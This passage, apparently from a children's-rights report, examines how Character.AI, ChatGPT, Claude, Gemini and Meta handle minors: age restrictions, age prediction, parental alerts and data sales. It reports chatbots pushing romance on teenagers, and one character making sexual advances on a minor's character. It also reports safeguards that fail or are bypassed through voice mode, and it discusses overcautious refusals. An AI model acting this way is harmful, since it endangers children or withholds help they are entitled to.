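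They also used characters to test limits and handle feelings. They insulted chatbots for fun and staged violent scenes. Some made "comfort bots" for exam nerves, break-ups or period pain, and others wanted sad stories to cry over. The team's earlier study, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2025), in *Rapid Analysis*, identified role-play and comfort bots as uses that young people had developed themselves, and argued for involving young people in the design.

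They complained that filters blocked harmless fantasy, such as a dragon attacking a village, and that characters pushed romance on users who did not want it. One user described a foster-father character who kept trying to touch her 16-year-old character when she came to him for comfort. Another suggested a rule that "if you want to do romance the bot asks for consent".

A company's Discord server attracts its keenest users, and a teenager harmed by the service would be less likely to be there. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, cover some of what that sample misses. They began with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities about chatbots of all kinds, not just Character.AI, and used keywords and an AI classifier to find posts that a teenager had probably written about relying on a companion. In a check on 1,000 posts, 95 per cent of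 the classifier's teenage labels were correct, though it missed about a quarter of the posts that should have counted.

They took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of these posts. Users described comfort, recognition and practice for real relationships, but also dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. Because the team searched for signs of overreliance, the study cannot show how common it is, but it shows that a person can know a chatbot is artificial and still feel guilt, grief or distress over it.

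#### How they took the restriction

Neither study asked teenagers about the November 2025 restriction, and Blake, Carter and Velloso stopped collecting posts eight months before it began. The closest evidence is about earlier changes. When the company tightened its filters under legal pressure, young users asked for a way to turn them off. Namvarpour and colleagues found that platform changes and service interruptions affected how much control users had over these relationships. They recommend that companies let users who leave take their histories with them, and give them emotional as well as technical support.

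In March 2025, users on the Discord server ran a poll on the youngest age at which somebody should use Character.AI unsupervised. Of about 4,000 respondents, 57 per cent chose 17 and another 22 per cent chose 16. The voters' ages are unknown, but in a community with so many minors, the result suggests that some teenagers thought the service unsuitable for unsupervised use by children a little younger than themselves.

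### Was the restriction necessary?

The test in paragraph 59 does not apply neatly to a company that withdraws a feature. These teenagers could still continue a story in a notebook or on a fan-fiction site, but Article 13 protects expression in any medium of the child's choice, and a character that replies is a different medium. The company's aim of protecting children's lives and health was plainly legitimate, so the remaining question is whether a milder measure would have achieved it.

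There is a good argument that no milder measure would have worked. The company updated its safety policies and removed characters, yet a newspaper reporter posing as a child could still obtain dangerous instructions, and some testers found that protections for teenagers disappeared in voice mode. Blake, Carter and Velloso found that characters drifted into romance even when their creators' descriptions ruled it out. If the model does not follow its instructions, a company cannot honestly promise parents a version without romance. Setzer's case also suggests that removing therapy chats while keeping fantasy role-play would not have been enough. Ending open-ended chat was also narrower than banning teenagers from the whole service, since they were to keep some creative tools.

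The opposing argument is that the same failures show poor effort. Harrison Dupré describes moderation that responded to bad publicity instead of preventing harm. Character.AI had never built a careful version for teenagers, so it could not know that one was impossible. It could have offered teenagers only characters that its own staff had checked, turned off voice, removed characters posing as therapists and ended sessions after an hour. It could also have set different rules for 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. Instead, it set a single age limit of 18, higher than the age most voters in the users' poll chose. The limit also treated a theatre troupe and a manipulative boyfriend alike.

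The wider policy debate is similarly divided. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that blanket bans and age verification are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. That is a reasonable general rule, but Character.AI's safeguards were aimed at documented harms and still failed.

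The two sides disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. The Committee on the Rights of the Child places it on whoever restricts children's expression, while Vosloo and Aptel place it on the company that wants to offer children a doubtful product. Vosloo and Aptel's approach fitted the situation in November 2025 better, because Character.AI had a record of failures, families had linked its product to deaths, and it had no tested alternative to offer. Ending open-ended chat for under-18s was justified as an emergency measure.

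The restriction is harder to defend as a permanent rule for 17-year-olds. An emergency measure needs a review date and a plan for finding something better. The company could have used its planned stories and videos for this by comparing them with tightly limited chat in a trial with teenagers who agreed to take part. It would also have needed to estimate how many teenagers had moved to adult accounts or other apps. Character.AI was the only companion service Common Sense Media tested that officially admitted teenagers, so any teenager who left it for a rival would have had to lie about their age. If many did, the restriction may have moved the danger elsewhere.

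### The conversations left behind

The company still held users' old conversations after the restriction ended new ones. On 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware to sell itself under court supervision. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The service kept running, and Character.AI's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) reminded users that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

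The sale covers more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The true number of minors is probably higher, because many accounts rely on the age the user gave. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*, reports that the sale includes users' chats, their IP addresses and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. Some of the chats are with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Minors have not been allowed to hold open-ended chats since November 2025, so most of their chats must be older than that.

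The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that nothing in the deal limited what a buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policy or honour deletion requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal also depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users' further consent. The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November, a day before the company chose it as the opening bidder. The judge then made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it.

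Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. That is less than $1.20 per American account, including the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney is paying another $20 million, mainly to license some of the technology. The sale still needs court approval, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the hearing dates as 7 and 8 December.

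Deleting the children's chats might not be enough. The company says it trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones points out that a model can retain personal details after its owner deletes the originals. One precedent for going further is a 2022 FTC order that required the diet company WW International to destroy models it had built with data from children under 13. The states have asked the judge to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, has also appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman.

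The company's chief executive said the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. But the restriction on under-18s is company policy, so the new owner could lift it unless the court or a law requires it.

In the Wren example, privacy ranked above dependence because nobody can take back a leaked conversation. Character.AI dealt with dependence first and kept teenagers' past conversations. If it had given them a chance to save their stories and then deleted the conversations when it stopped them from chatting, it would have had far less of their private information to sell.

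### The six questions applied to Character.AI

1. **Were all rights considered?** There is no sign of it. The company's public measures concern safety, and the outside auditors had to raise expression, play and disability themselves.
2. **Before launch?** No. One founder described the strategy as to "launch something general, and let people find the use cases". The restriction came only after children had used the service for years.
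3. **With children consulted?** The auditors found too little evidence to judge. Young users were discussing their wishes in detail on the company's own Discord server, so asking them would have been easy.
4. **With results published?** The company announced its decisions, but the record examined here contains no published child rights assessment. Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone found that none of the five companies in their audit had published policies explaining how it dealt with differences in age and development.
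5. **With the least restrictive measure chosen?** Not shown. Stopping the conversations was defensible in an emergency, but the company made no public case for treating a 17-year-old like a 13-year-old.
6. **With a remedy open to the child?** Barely. A child could delete an account, but the auditors found no mechanism designed to help children report harm and get help. The main remedy was a lawsuit, which took Garcia two years.

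## ChatGPT: age prediction, parental controls and rules for teenagers

OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT is milder than Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, but it also depends on knowing which users are minors. Teenagers aged 13 to 17 can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI moves them to a more cautious version, ChatGPT for Teens. Because some children give a false date of birth, OpenAI also predicts users' ages from how they use the service.

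ChatGPT is the chatbot children are most likely to know. In a 2026 survey cited in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, 67 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40 per cent named ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. The youngest respondents were below OpenAI's minimum age of 13.

### From the Raine lawsuit to a teenage version

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The family claims that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI introduces parental controls*. OpenAI denies the allegations.

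A month after the family sued, OpenAI released parental controls. In December 2025 it added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. It introduced age prediction in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August.

The parental controls came so soon after the lawsuit that the two are very likely connected. The later steps had more than one cause. In *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, Panzer (2026) counts seven lawsuits against OpenAI in 2025 over psychological harm. CDO Magazine reported that 42 state attorneys general urged large technology companies in December 2025 to protect children better. OpenAI presents all these measures as part of its continuing work on teenagers' safety.

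### What a user judged to be under 18 gets

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI switches on for an account, not a separate app or model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company switches them on automatically if users give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

The Model Spec contains ChatGPT's content rules for teenagers. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments. The model should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships, avoid talking down to teenagers or treating them as adults, and be open about what they can expect. It should take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexual role-play, explicit content, dangerous activities, drugs, body image and eating disorders,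 and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

The first commitment is hard to reconcile with the Convention, under which no right outranks another. Taken literally, it would let an overcautious company refuse almost any question about drugs. But OpenAI says elsewhere that the safeguards should preserve teenagers' ability to "learn, create, and explore". Its rules restrict explicit material and direct a teenager in danger towards help, so the headline of an Associated Press report, Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026), overstates them. Refusing to discuss either subject would fail the necessity test in General comment No. 25, and it could leave a suicidal teenager without an answer.

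In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its rules on the model's relationships with teenagers. The model should avoid romantic talk with them, do nothing to make them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. Under the Model Spec passages quoted by Common Sense Media, it also should not imply that it has a body or take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, however mild.

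On romance, the ban is close to the distinction drawn earlier between helping a 16-year-old write a love story and acting as her boyfriend. On violence, it is stricter than protecting teenagers requires. On a plain reading, it would stop a 14-year-old from playing a knight fighting a dragon, and Article 31 protects that kind of play. Character.AI's young users made a similar complaint.

Most of the other features concern homework and habits. Study Mode guides pupils through a problem with hints and questions, and ChatGPT reminds them of it when they seem to want a finished assignment. ChatGPT also prompts teenagers to take breaks, repeatedly tells them that it is an AI, and warns them before they upload some images. OpenAI does not show them advertisements, and in this respect ChatGPT does better than Snap's My AI.

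Two default settings are harder to defend. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI can use a linked teenager's conversations to improve its models unless someone turns that setting off. It would be fairer, as argued earlier, to leave children's conversations out of training until the child agrees. Common Sense Media's testers found that memory is also on by default. This is more reasonable for a general-purpose assistant that helps with revision than for a companion app, but a lonely 15-year-old can also use ChatGPT as a companion, and the default is the same.

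### How the rules held up in tests

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends ChatGPT to behave. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it, to test what teenagers actually get. ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit sexual role-play. After the launch, however, it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that child psychiatrists had decided in advance were warranted, and it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person. Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off it until the company could offer something safer.

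OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the testers could not separate the effect of the teenage version from that of a new model. They ran every test from accounts in the San Francisco area and did not try voice mode. The one-in-four figure does not depend on the comparison, though, and it concerns the situation where a failure matters most.

The homework tests were closer to a before-and-after experiment. With Study Mode off, the new reminder appeared in 91 per cent of runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs. Before the launch, it had done so in about 80 per cent. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode, but a teenager can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from the message. OpenAI argues that the option to see the answer gives teenagers agency. That is a fair argument from Article 12 for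 a 17-year-old, but a weaker one for a 13-year-old with an assignment due in 15 minutes, especially since the mathematics students described earlier did worse after practising with a chatbot that just gave them answers.

Teenagers can make ChatGPT's style warmer and more enthusiastic. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media at the launch, raise the concern that a teenager may become attached to a chatbot with a warm, customised voice even if it never claims to have feelings. A content test may not catch this problem.

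### Ways of establishing a user's age

All these rules depend on OpenAI recognising a teenager, and there are several ways to do that. In *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 85 publications and found researchers using "age verification" to mean document checks, algorithmic guesses, stated ages and simple access rules. The confusion matters because a company can record a user as "over 18" based on either a passport or a typed date of birth, and the record doesn't show which it used.

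| Method | What the company relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The age the user types in | A child can lie |
| Document check | A passport or other official identity document | It reveals who the user is and excludes people without papers |
| Estimation | A face, a voice or behaviour | It makes mistakes, and a face or voice is sensitive data |
| Inference | Data the service already holds, such as the age of the account | It makes mistakes, and the company has to analyse everybody's use |
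| Parental confirmation | A parent's word or consent | The company must check that the adult is the parent, and the child needs a parent who will help |

Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, judge each method by its effectiveness, its side effects and whether users accept it. Acceptance matters because people avoid checks they dislike, so an unpopular method protects fewer children. They interpret EU data protection law as making document checks disproportionate for most low-risk services. Under the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms, which they summarise, companies should choose the least intrusive of the methods that work about equally well.

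That favours inference as a first step, because it requires no new information from the user, with documents reserved for disputes. But inference still intrudes on privacy in a way users may not notice. A company that infers age from conversations uses what adults and children confide for a purpose they did not have in mind.

Parental confirmation also has a problem with acceptance. Torney and Radesky say that parental controls on social media did not help most families, because people did not understand or adopt them. They asked how many parents and teenagers had linked their ChatGPT accounts.

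#### How accurate the guesses are

Accuracy has received less attention than privacy. Of the publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 25 raised accuracy, error or fairness and 52 raised rights and access.

Error rates in age estimation can depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Stewart, Kraus and colleagues played recordings of 278 children aged 5 to 11 to general-purpose AI models and asked whether each speaker was over 13. The models wrongly answered yes in 2.5 to 42.5 per cent of responses, depending on the model and the type of recording. Every model that answered also judged some of the children to be over 18.

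A child who can retry an age check will often pass it eventually. One model was wrong in only 6.1 per cent of its answers about recordings with background noise, but over 27 attempts per child it was wrong about 68 per cent of the children at least once.

Refusals changed the results too. In one test, GPT-4o's error rate was 42.5 per cent among the answers it gave. Treating every refusal as "child" lowered the rate to 14.7 per cent, while treating every refusal as "adult" raised it to 80.1 per cent. The public therefore learns very little from a single accuracy figure unless the company explains how it counts unclear cases.

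The team also found that a fault in a software library had garbled the recordings sent to one model without producing an error message. The model then confidently described young children as in their thirties and forties. Asking two questions and accepting a speaker as over 13 only when both answers agreed brought the error rate below 3 per cent in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

The experiment did not test ChatGPT's age predictor, which can draw on a long record of use instead of a few seconds of speech. It also used older models, and every speaker was a child, so it could not show whether systems mistake adults for children. It is still relevant to typed conversations, because two of the models judged more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds to be over 13 when given transcripts instead of recordings. This suggests that a few sentences of text are weak evidence of age.

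### How ChatGPT predicts age, and how a user can object

According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers the general topics users discuss, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. It mainly infers age from these signals, though OpenAI said in January 2026 that the system also uses the age a user states. In December 2025, OpenAI had promised to apply the under-18 experience whenever it was unsure of a user's age.

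The age prediction can change at any time. If it moves an adult's account into the teenage version, the account keeps working and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, checks the user's age using a live selfie, an identity document or, in Italy, possibly both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age result. After verification, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. Anyone can email OpenAI to object to its use of data for age prediction.

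This is a workable appeal for a wrongly classified adult, and few adults will need to show a document unless they want the restrictions lifted, but it does little for children. A 13-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to appeal, and a mature 17-year-old cannot appeal against rules written for everyone from 13 to 17. A teenager who does not want OpenAI to analyse her conversations to estimate her age can avoid this only by submitting a selfie or an identity document, if that option is available on her account.

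Common Sense Media found a more basic fault when its testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and used them over many days. The accounts never switched to the teenage version, even when a tester said she was 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The predictor may need a longer history than these accounts had, but acting on a user's statement that she is 13 doesn't require a prediction.

### An illustration: one million users

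OpenAI says its age prediction is imperfect, but its help page gives no error rates. The figures below are invented to show how such a system behaves.

Suppose a chatbot has one million users and 10 per cent of them are minors. Its age-prediction system misses 10 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. It therefore flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 minors. Even with a 5 per cent error rate, adults make up a third of the people flagged because they outnumber minors nine to one.

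Systems of this kind usually give each user a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it flags the account. Moving that threshold reduces one error and increases the other:

| When the company flags an account | Minors missed | Adults flagged | All users flagged | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly certain | 30,000 (30%) | 9,000 (1%) | 79,000 | 11% |
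| Starting example | 10,000 (10%) | 45,000 (5%) | 135,000 | 33% |
| On slight suspicion | 3,000 (3%) | 135,000 (15%) | 232,000 | 58% |

Moving from the first row to the second protects 20,000 more minors and inconveniences 36,000 more adults, or about two adults for each minor. Moving from the second row to the third protects another 7,000 minors and inconveniences 90,000 more adults, or about 13 for each minor. The ratio rises because the minors who are hardest to identify are those who behave most like adults.

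The right threshold depends on what a flagged user loses, and milder restrictions make it easier to justify a threshold that protects more teenagers. In ChatGPT for Teens, an adult wrongly flagged as a teenager can still ask questions, write and work, but loses some role-play and graphic content until she verifies her age. A 13-year-old whom the system misses loses the content safeguards and any alert to her parents, and may see advertisements. Wrongly flagging 13 adults for each child identified may therefore be acceptable, which supports OpenAI's promise to choose the teenage version when in doubt. On a service that shuts under-18s out of chat, as Character.AI did, every wrongly flagged adult loses the main product, so the same threshold would be much harder to justify.

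The starting example also leaves out that users who admit to being under 18 go into the teenage version without any prediction. If 80,000 of the 100,000 minors do so, the system has to find the remaining 20,000 among 920,000 people who say they are adults. With the same error rates, it catches 18,000, misses 2,000 and still flags 45,000 adults, so five of every seven people it flags are adults. If half of those adults appeal, Persona processes 22,500 selfies or identity documents so that the company can protect 18,000 children.

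To judge such a system, a regulator needs both error rates, as well as the number of users who gave an adult age and the number who appealed. OpenAI could publish all of these without helping anyone evade the system.

### Alerts to parents and the child's privacy

Parental controls work through linked accounts. At launch, OpenAI said that either the parent or the teenager could send an invitation, which the other had to accept. If the teenager later unlinks the accounts, the parent is notified. A linked parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and manage settings such as the sensitive-content filter, which the teenager cannot turn off. The parent cannot read the teenager's conversations.

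Alerts are the exception to that privacy. OpenAI says its systems and trained reviewers may notify a linked parent when they identify signs of serious self-harm, or when the company bans the teenager's account for violent activity. It says violence alerts should not cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August 2026 it added alerts about eating disorders.

Common Sense Media tested whether parents receive the alerts. Its testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and held conversations of up to an hour that explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these parent accounts received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Accounts that testers used for weeks produced four alerts. Two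 came before the August launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch arrived within the hour, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts depend more on accumulated history than on what a teenager says in one conversation. Four alerts are too few to prove this, but they show that a parent may get no alert even when something is wrong.

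#### When an alert would help and when it would not

Four fictional teenagers from Common Sense Media's tests show why neither parents' right to guide their child (Article 5) nor the child's right to privacy (Article 16) is enough on its own to settle the question of alerts.

Vivian, 17, has already been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and now reports fainting. Her parents very probably know about the illness, so an alert would reveal little, and it could get her to a doctor. The case for telling them is strong, even though she is nearly an adult.

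Elise is 16 and has hidden her purging from her family for a year. An alert would expose it, and she might never confide in a chatbot or anyone else again. Her health is in real danger, but probably not within the hour. ChatGPT could first press her to tell someone herself and offer to help her find the words, then send an alert if the danger grows.

Priya, who is 13, asks for help to injure herself more seriously. She is young and in immediate danger, so somebody nearby needs to know. Her father is absent and her mother has a serious psychiatric condition. The alert should still go out, but if it only named the topic, her mother would have little idea what to do next.

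Amara, 14, wants to end her life. Her mother is dead and she lives with an abusive father. One scripted test message warned that the father would kill the child if he were contacted. The test counted the missing alert as a failure, though its absence may have been safer for Amara. She needs help from an adult other than her father, through a crisis line or a child protection service.

A system that reacts only to the topic would treat all four alike. OpenAI's human reviewers could prevent that, because they can see from the surrounding conversation that the father is the danger. But this means a stranger reads some of the most private things a child has ever written. In rare, urgent cases, that is a smaller intrusion than sending the information to the wrong parent.

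A teenager can refuse to link her account to a parent's, but this gives her limited protection from a violent or controlling father. He may demand that she accept, and if she later unlinks, the notice he receives could put her at risk. The earlier proposal that a child name a trusted adult in advance would help her, as long as the company did not notify a parent of the change if she has reported that parent for abuse.

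Supporters of stronger alerts can reply that such refinements take time. Common Sense Media reports that some AI mental health apps designed for teenagers responded to similar disclosures by phoning a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. If a company had to choose one rule for every teenager at risk of suicide, alerting a parent would probably save more lives than not alerting one, since most parents are not dangerous. But a single rule fits poorly with the Committee's principle that monitoring should loosen with age, and OpenAI offers parents much the same controls over a 17-year-old as over a 13-year-old.

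ChatGPT sends no alerts about teenagers whose parents never link an account. These teenagers still get the rest of the teenage version, including referrals to crisis services. Because there are no alerts, missing one in four referrals is more serious for them than for other users.

### The six questions applied to ChatGPT

1. **Were all rights considered?** More than at Character.AI. OpenAI's rules cover safety, learning and some privacy, and they mention creating and exploring. But they put safety ahead of other goals, and the ban on first-person violent role-play leaves little room for ordinary play.
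2. **Before launch?** No. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the parental controls almost three years later, and the teenage version in August 2026.
3. **With children consulted?** OpenAI's announcements credit psychologists, physicians and teachers, and the American Psychological Association reviewed a draft of the under-18 principles. Teenagers appear in them as examples of successful users, with no sign that they helped to write the rules.
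4. **With results published?** Partly. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and has begun to include tests on under-18 safety in its system cards, the reports it issues with new models. Those tests cover harmful content. They do not replace a child rights impact assessment, and the help page on age prediction gives no error rates.
5. **With the least restrictive measure chosen?** Largely. Teenagers keep most of the service, and adults need to show a face or a document only to lift the restrictions. The single band from 13 to 17 and the training setting that is on by default count against it.
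6. **With a remedy open to the child?** Only in part. A user can appeal against moderation decisions, as OpenAI explains to users in Brazil, or object to age prediction by email. The appeal over age serves adults. A child whom the chatbot has harmed still depends on a lawsuit, and in the Raine case the parents had to bring it after their son's death. Ma and colleagues found the same gap in the research, which rarely identifies who is responsible when an age check wrongly excludes a child or what the child can do about it.

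## Claude, Gemini and Meta AI: three other entry rules

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT from the age of 13, under special rules. Anthropic requires users of its consumer app, Claude, to be at least 18. Google lets parents give children under 13 access to its chatbot, Gemini. Meta let teenagers talk to AI characters until January 2026, when it withdrew their access.

### Anthropic: adults only

In a December 2025 post, Anthropic said it requires Claude.ai users to be 18 or over because younger users run a greater risk of adverse effects from talking to chatbots. The company offered no evidence for this in the post and did not distinguish a 13-year-old's risk from a 17-year-old's. The claim is plausible, but most of the research behind it is indirect.

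Claude users affirm that they are adults when they sign up. If someone later mentions being under 18, a classifier (a small AI model that scans conversations) flags the account, and Anthropic disables it if a review confirms that it belongs to a minor. In December 2025 the company was also building a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, it was disabling accounts on "indicators of minor activity" and inviting their owners to prove their age through Yoti, an outside age-verification company. A user can take a selfie for an age estimate, photograph an identity document or share a proof of age from Yoti's own app. Yoti deletes the images after the check and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed.

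The privacy policy Anthropic introduced on 8 July is broader. Biometric Update reports that it covers facial images and templates of a user's facial geometry, probably because Anthropic had also begun some identity checks in April.

In some US states, new laws require app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, the Claude mobile app blocks anyone the store identifies as under 18. Anthropic cannot correct a wrong age, so the user has to contact Apple or Google. In a family account, a parent may have set the age.

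These methods give teenagers a reason to hide their age. A 16-year-old who mentions her age while asking about antidepressants may get a more careful answer but later lose her account. If she doesn't mention it, she keeps the account but gets an answer written for adults. On ChatGPT, mentioning her age is supposed to move her to the teenage version, so she has less reason to hide it.

An adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a teenager loses the whole account until they prove their age. The company therefore has more reason than OpenAI to wait for strong evidence before disabling an account, which lets more teenagers keep using Claude.

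#### Which rights the rule serves

An adults-only rule removes a known risk, and so serves the rights to life and health in Articles 6 and 24. But it sets aside the rights to seek information and to education in Articles 13 and 28, because it takes no account of children's evolving capacities and excludes a 17-year-old revising chemistry along with a 13-year-old looking for a friend.

The Convention does not oblige a private company to serve children. Anthropic's rule is proportionate partly because other assistants admit teenagers, which limits the harm. The harm would be much larger if every capable assistant shut them out. A government that imposed the same rule on the whole market would have to justify it under the test for limits on expression, and I doubt it could for 16- and 17-year-olds.

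Anthropic has also not designed default settings for teenagers who use Claude anyway, because Claude officially has no users under 18. Common Sense Media's *Claude*, a risk assessment from March 2026, criticises Anthropic for using conversations to train its models unless the user opts out, and for extending the time it keeps conversations from 30 days to as long as five years. Those defaults are debatable for adults, and for a 14-year-old they fall well short of the separate, informed consent that Article 16 points towards.

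### Children can still reach Claude through other companies

Anthropic's age limit applies to its own consumer products. Another company can build Claude into a homework tutor for ten-year-olds through the API, the connection that lets its software send text to the model and receive replies.

Anthropic publishes guidelines for organisations that use its models in products for young users. These organisations should add safety measures suited to their product, which may include age verification, content filters, monitoring and advice for young users. They have to obey child safety and privacy laws, such as COPPA, the US law on collecting data from children under 13, and should state publicly that they comply. They also have to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Anthropic may supply a child-safety system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts,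 and expects these organisations to use it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, sets further rules for every developer. It defines a minor as anyone under 18, in every country, and forbids anyone to use Claude to sexualise minors, even in fiction or role-play. It also bans erotic chat with users of any age, and products that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. The ban on erotic chat is more reliable than an age limit because it doesn't depend on knowing which users are children.

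Anthropic's guidelines on minors are weaker than its *Child safety guidance for developers* suggests. The guidance describes them as required safeguards, but the guidelines themselves list the technical measures as examples to choose from. Anthropic audits organisations periodically and may ask one with a high rate of violations to adopt the measures. An organisation that refuses, or keeps breaking the rules, can lose its account. A developer could therefore launch a children's product with an AI notice, a legal statement and weak filters, and Anthropic might step in only after violations had accumulated.

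Anthropic argues that developers understand best how their own users behave. This is convincing for a school reading app, where the developer knows the pupils' ages and a teacher is in the room, but less so for a companion app that profits from long conversations, because its developer has a financial reason not to act on what it knows. The guidelines do not mention consulting children or assessing the effects on their rights, and a company in Anthropic's position could make both a condition of access.

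### Google: Gemini for children under 13

According to 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025), Google told parents by email in April 2025 that children under 13 would soon be able to use Gemini for homework, questions and stories. Parents manage these children's supervised accounts through the Family Link app. The age threshold is 13 in the United States and differs in some other countries.

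According to Google's help pages, Gemini stays off until a parent turns it on. The parent gets an email when the child first opens it and can switch it off again at any time. Minors get extra content filters, some meant to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions, or from role-playing as a harmful character. These are among the limits derived earlier from Articles 13, 14 and 17. Google also blocks the "Hey Google" voice command in Gemini for under-13s and points them to Guided Learning, which gives clues and explanations to help them work out the answer.

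Google asks parents to explain that Gemini is not a friend, that it can sound overly encouraging, and that children should not discuss personal problems or secrets with it. That is good advice for most families. But a 10-year-old who is frightened of someone at home may confide in Gemini because she cannot confide in a parent. Google's guidance for parents does not cover what Gemini should do in that case.

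#### Data and advertising

Under-13s cannot use Keep Activity, the setting that saves Gemini chats to a user's Google account. For most children this is a better default than a long record, though it leaves less for a parent or investigator to review if something goes wrong.

It is less clear whether children see any advertisements inside Gemini, because Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* covers the company's services in general. The disclosure refers to limits on personalised advertising, and Google lets parents decide whether a child can manage her own activity settings. Google tells parents that supervised children may still see contextual advertisements, which are chosen to match what is on the screen instead of a profile of the user. On a web page about football, such advertising avoids the commercial profiling that the Committee wants states to ban. In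 a conversation, what is on the screen is what the child has just said about herself, so contextual advertising is no longer distinct from profiling.

#### How far it depends on parents

Supervised access preserves a child's rights to information, learning and play, and gives parents the guiding role that Article 5 describes. But parents may not know enough to guide their children, since few of those UNICEF surveyed had ever used AI.

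The default setting matters more than the parental controls. Teenagers can use ChatGPT whether or not a parent links an account, but a 9-year-old with a supervised Google account can't use Gemini if her parents never open Family Link. Google's design therefore errs on the side of safety when parents are absent, but children with busy or less confident parents miss out on help with schoolwork, which raises a question of non-discrimination under Article 2.

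Once a parent has turned Gemini on, the design no longer defaults to the safe option if the parent does nothing more. Google asks parents to supervise its use, but nobody checks whether they do.

Google does not offer Gemini to supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It gives no reason on its help page, but the most likely one is strict data protection law. Oddly, this means a 12-year-old in the United States, which has not ratified the Convention, can use a version of Gemini made for her age, while one in Britain cannot.

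### Meta: characters for teenagers

Meta runs a general assistant, Meta AI, and a range of AI characters, which are closer to companion chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document on acceptable chatbot replies, written for the people building and training the chatbots. The rules allowed "sensual" conversations with underage users, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, and flirting and romantic role-play with minors, according to Particle.news' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures*.

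Reuters reported that Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after the agency asked about them. The document did prohibit chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but that rule did not cover teenagers aged 13 to 17, whom Article 34 protects equally from sexual exploitation.

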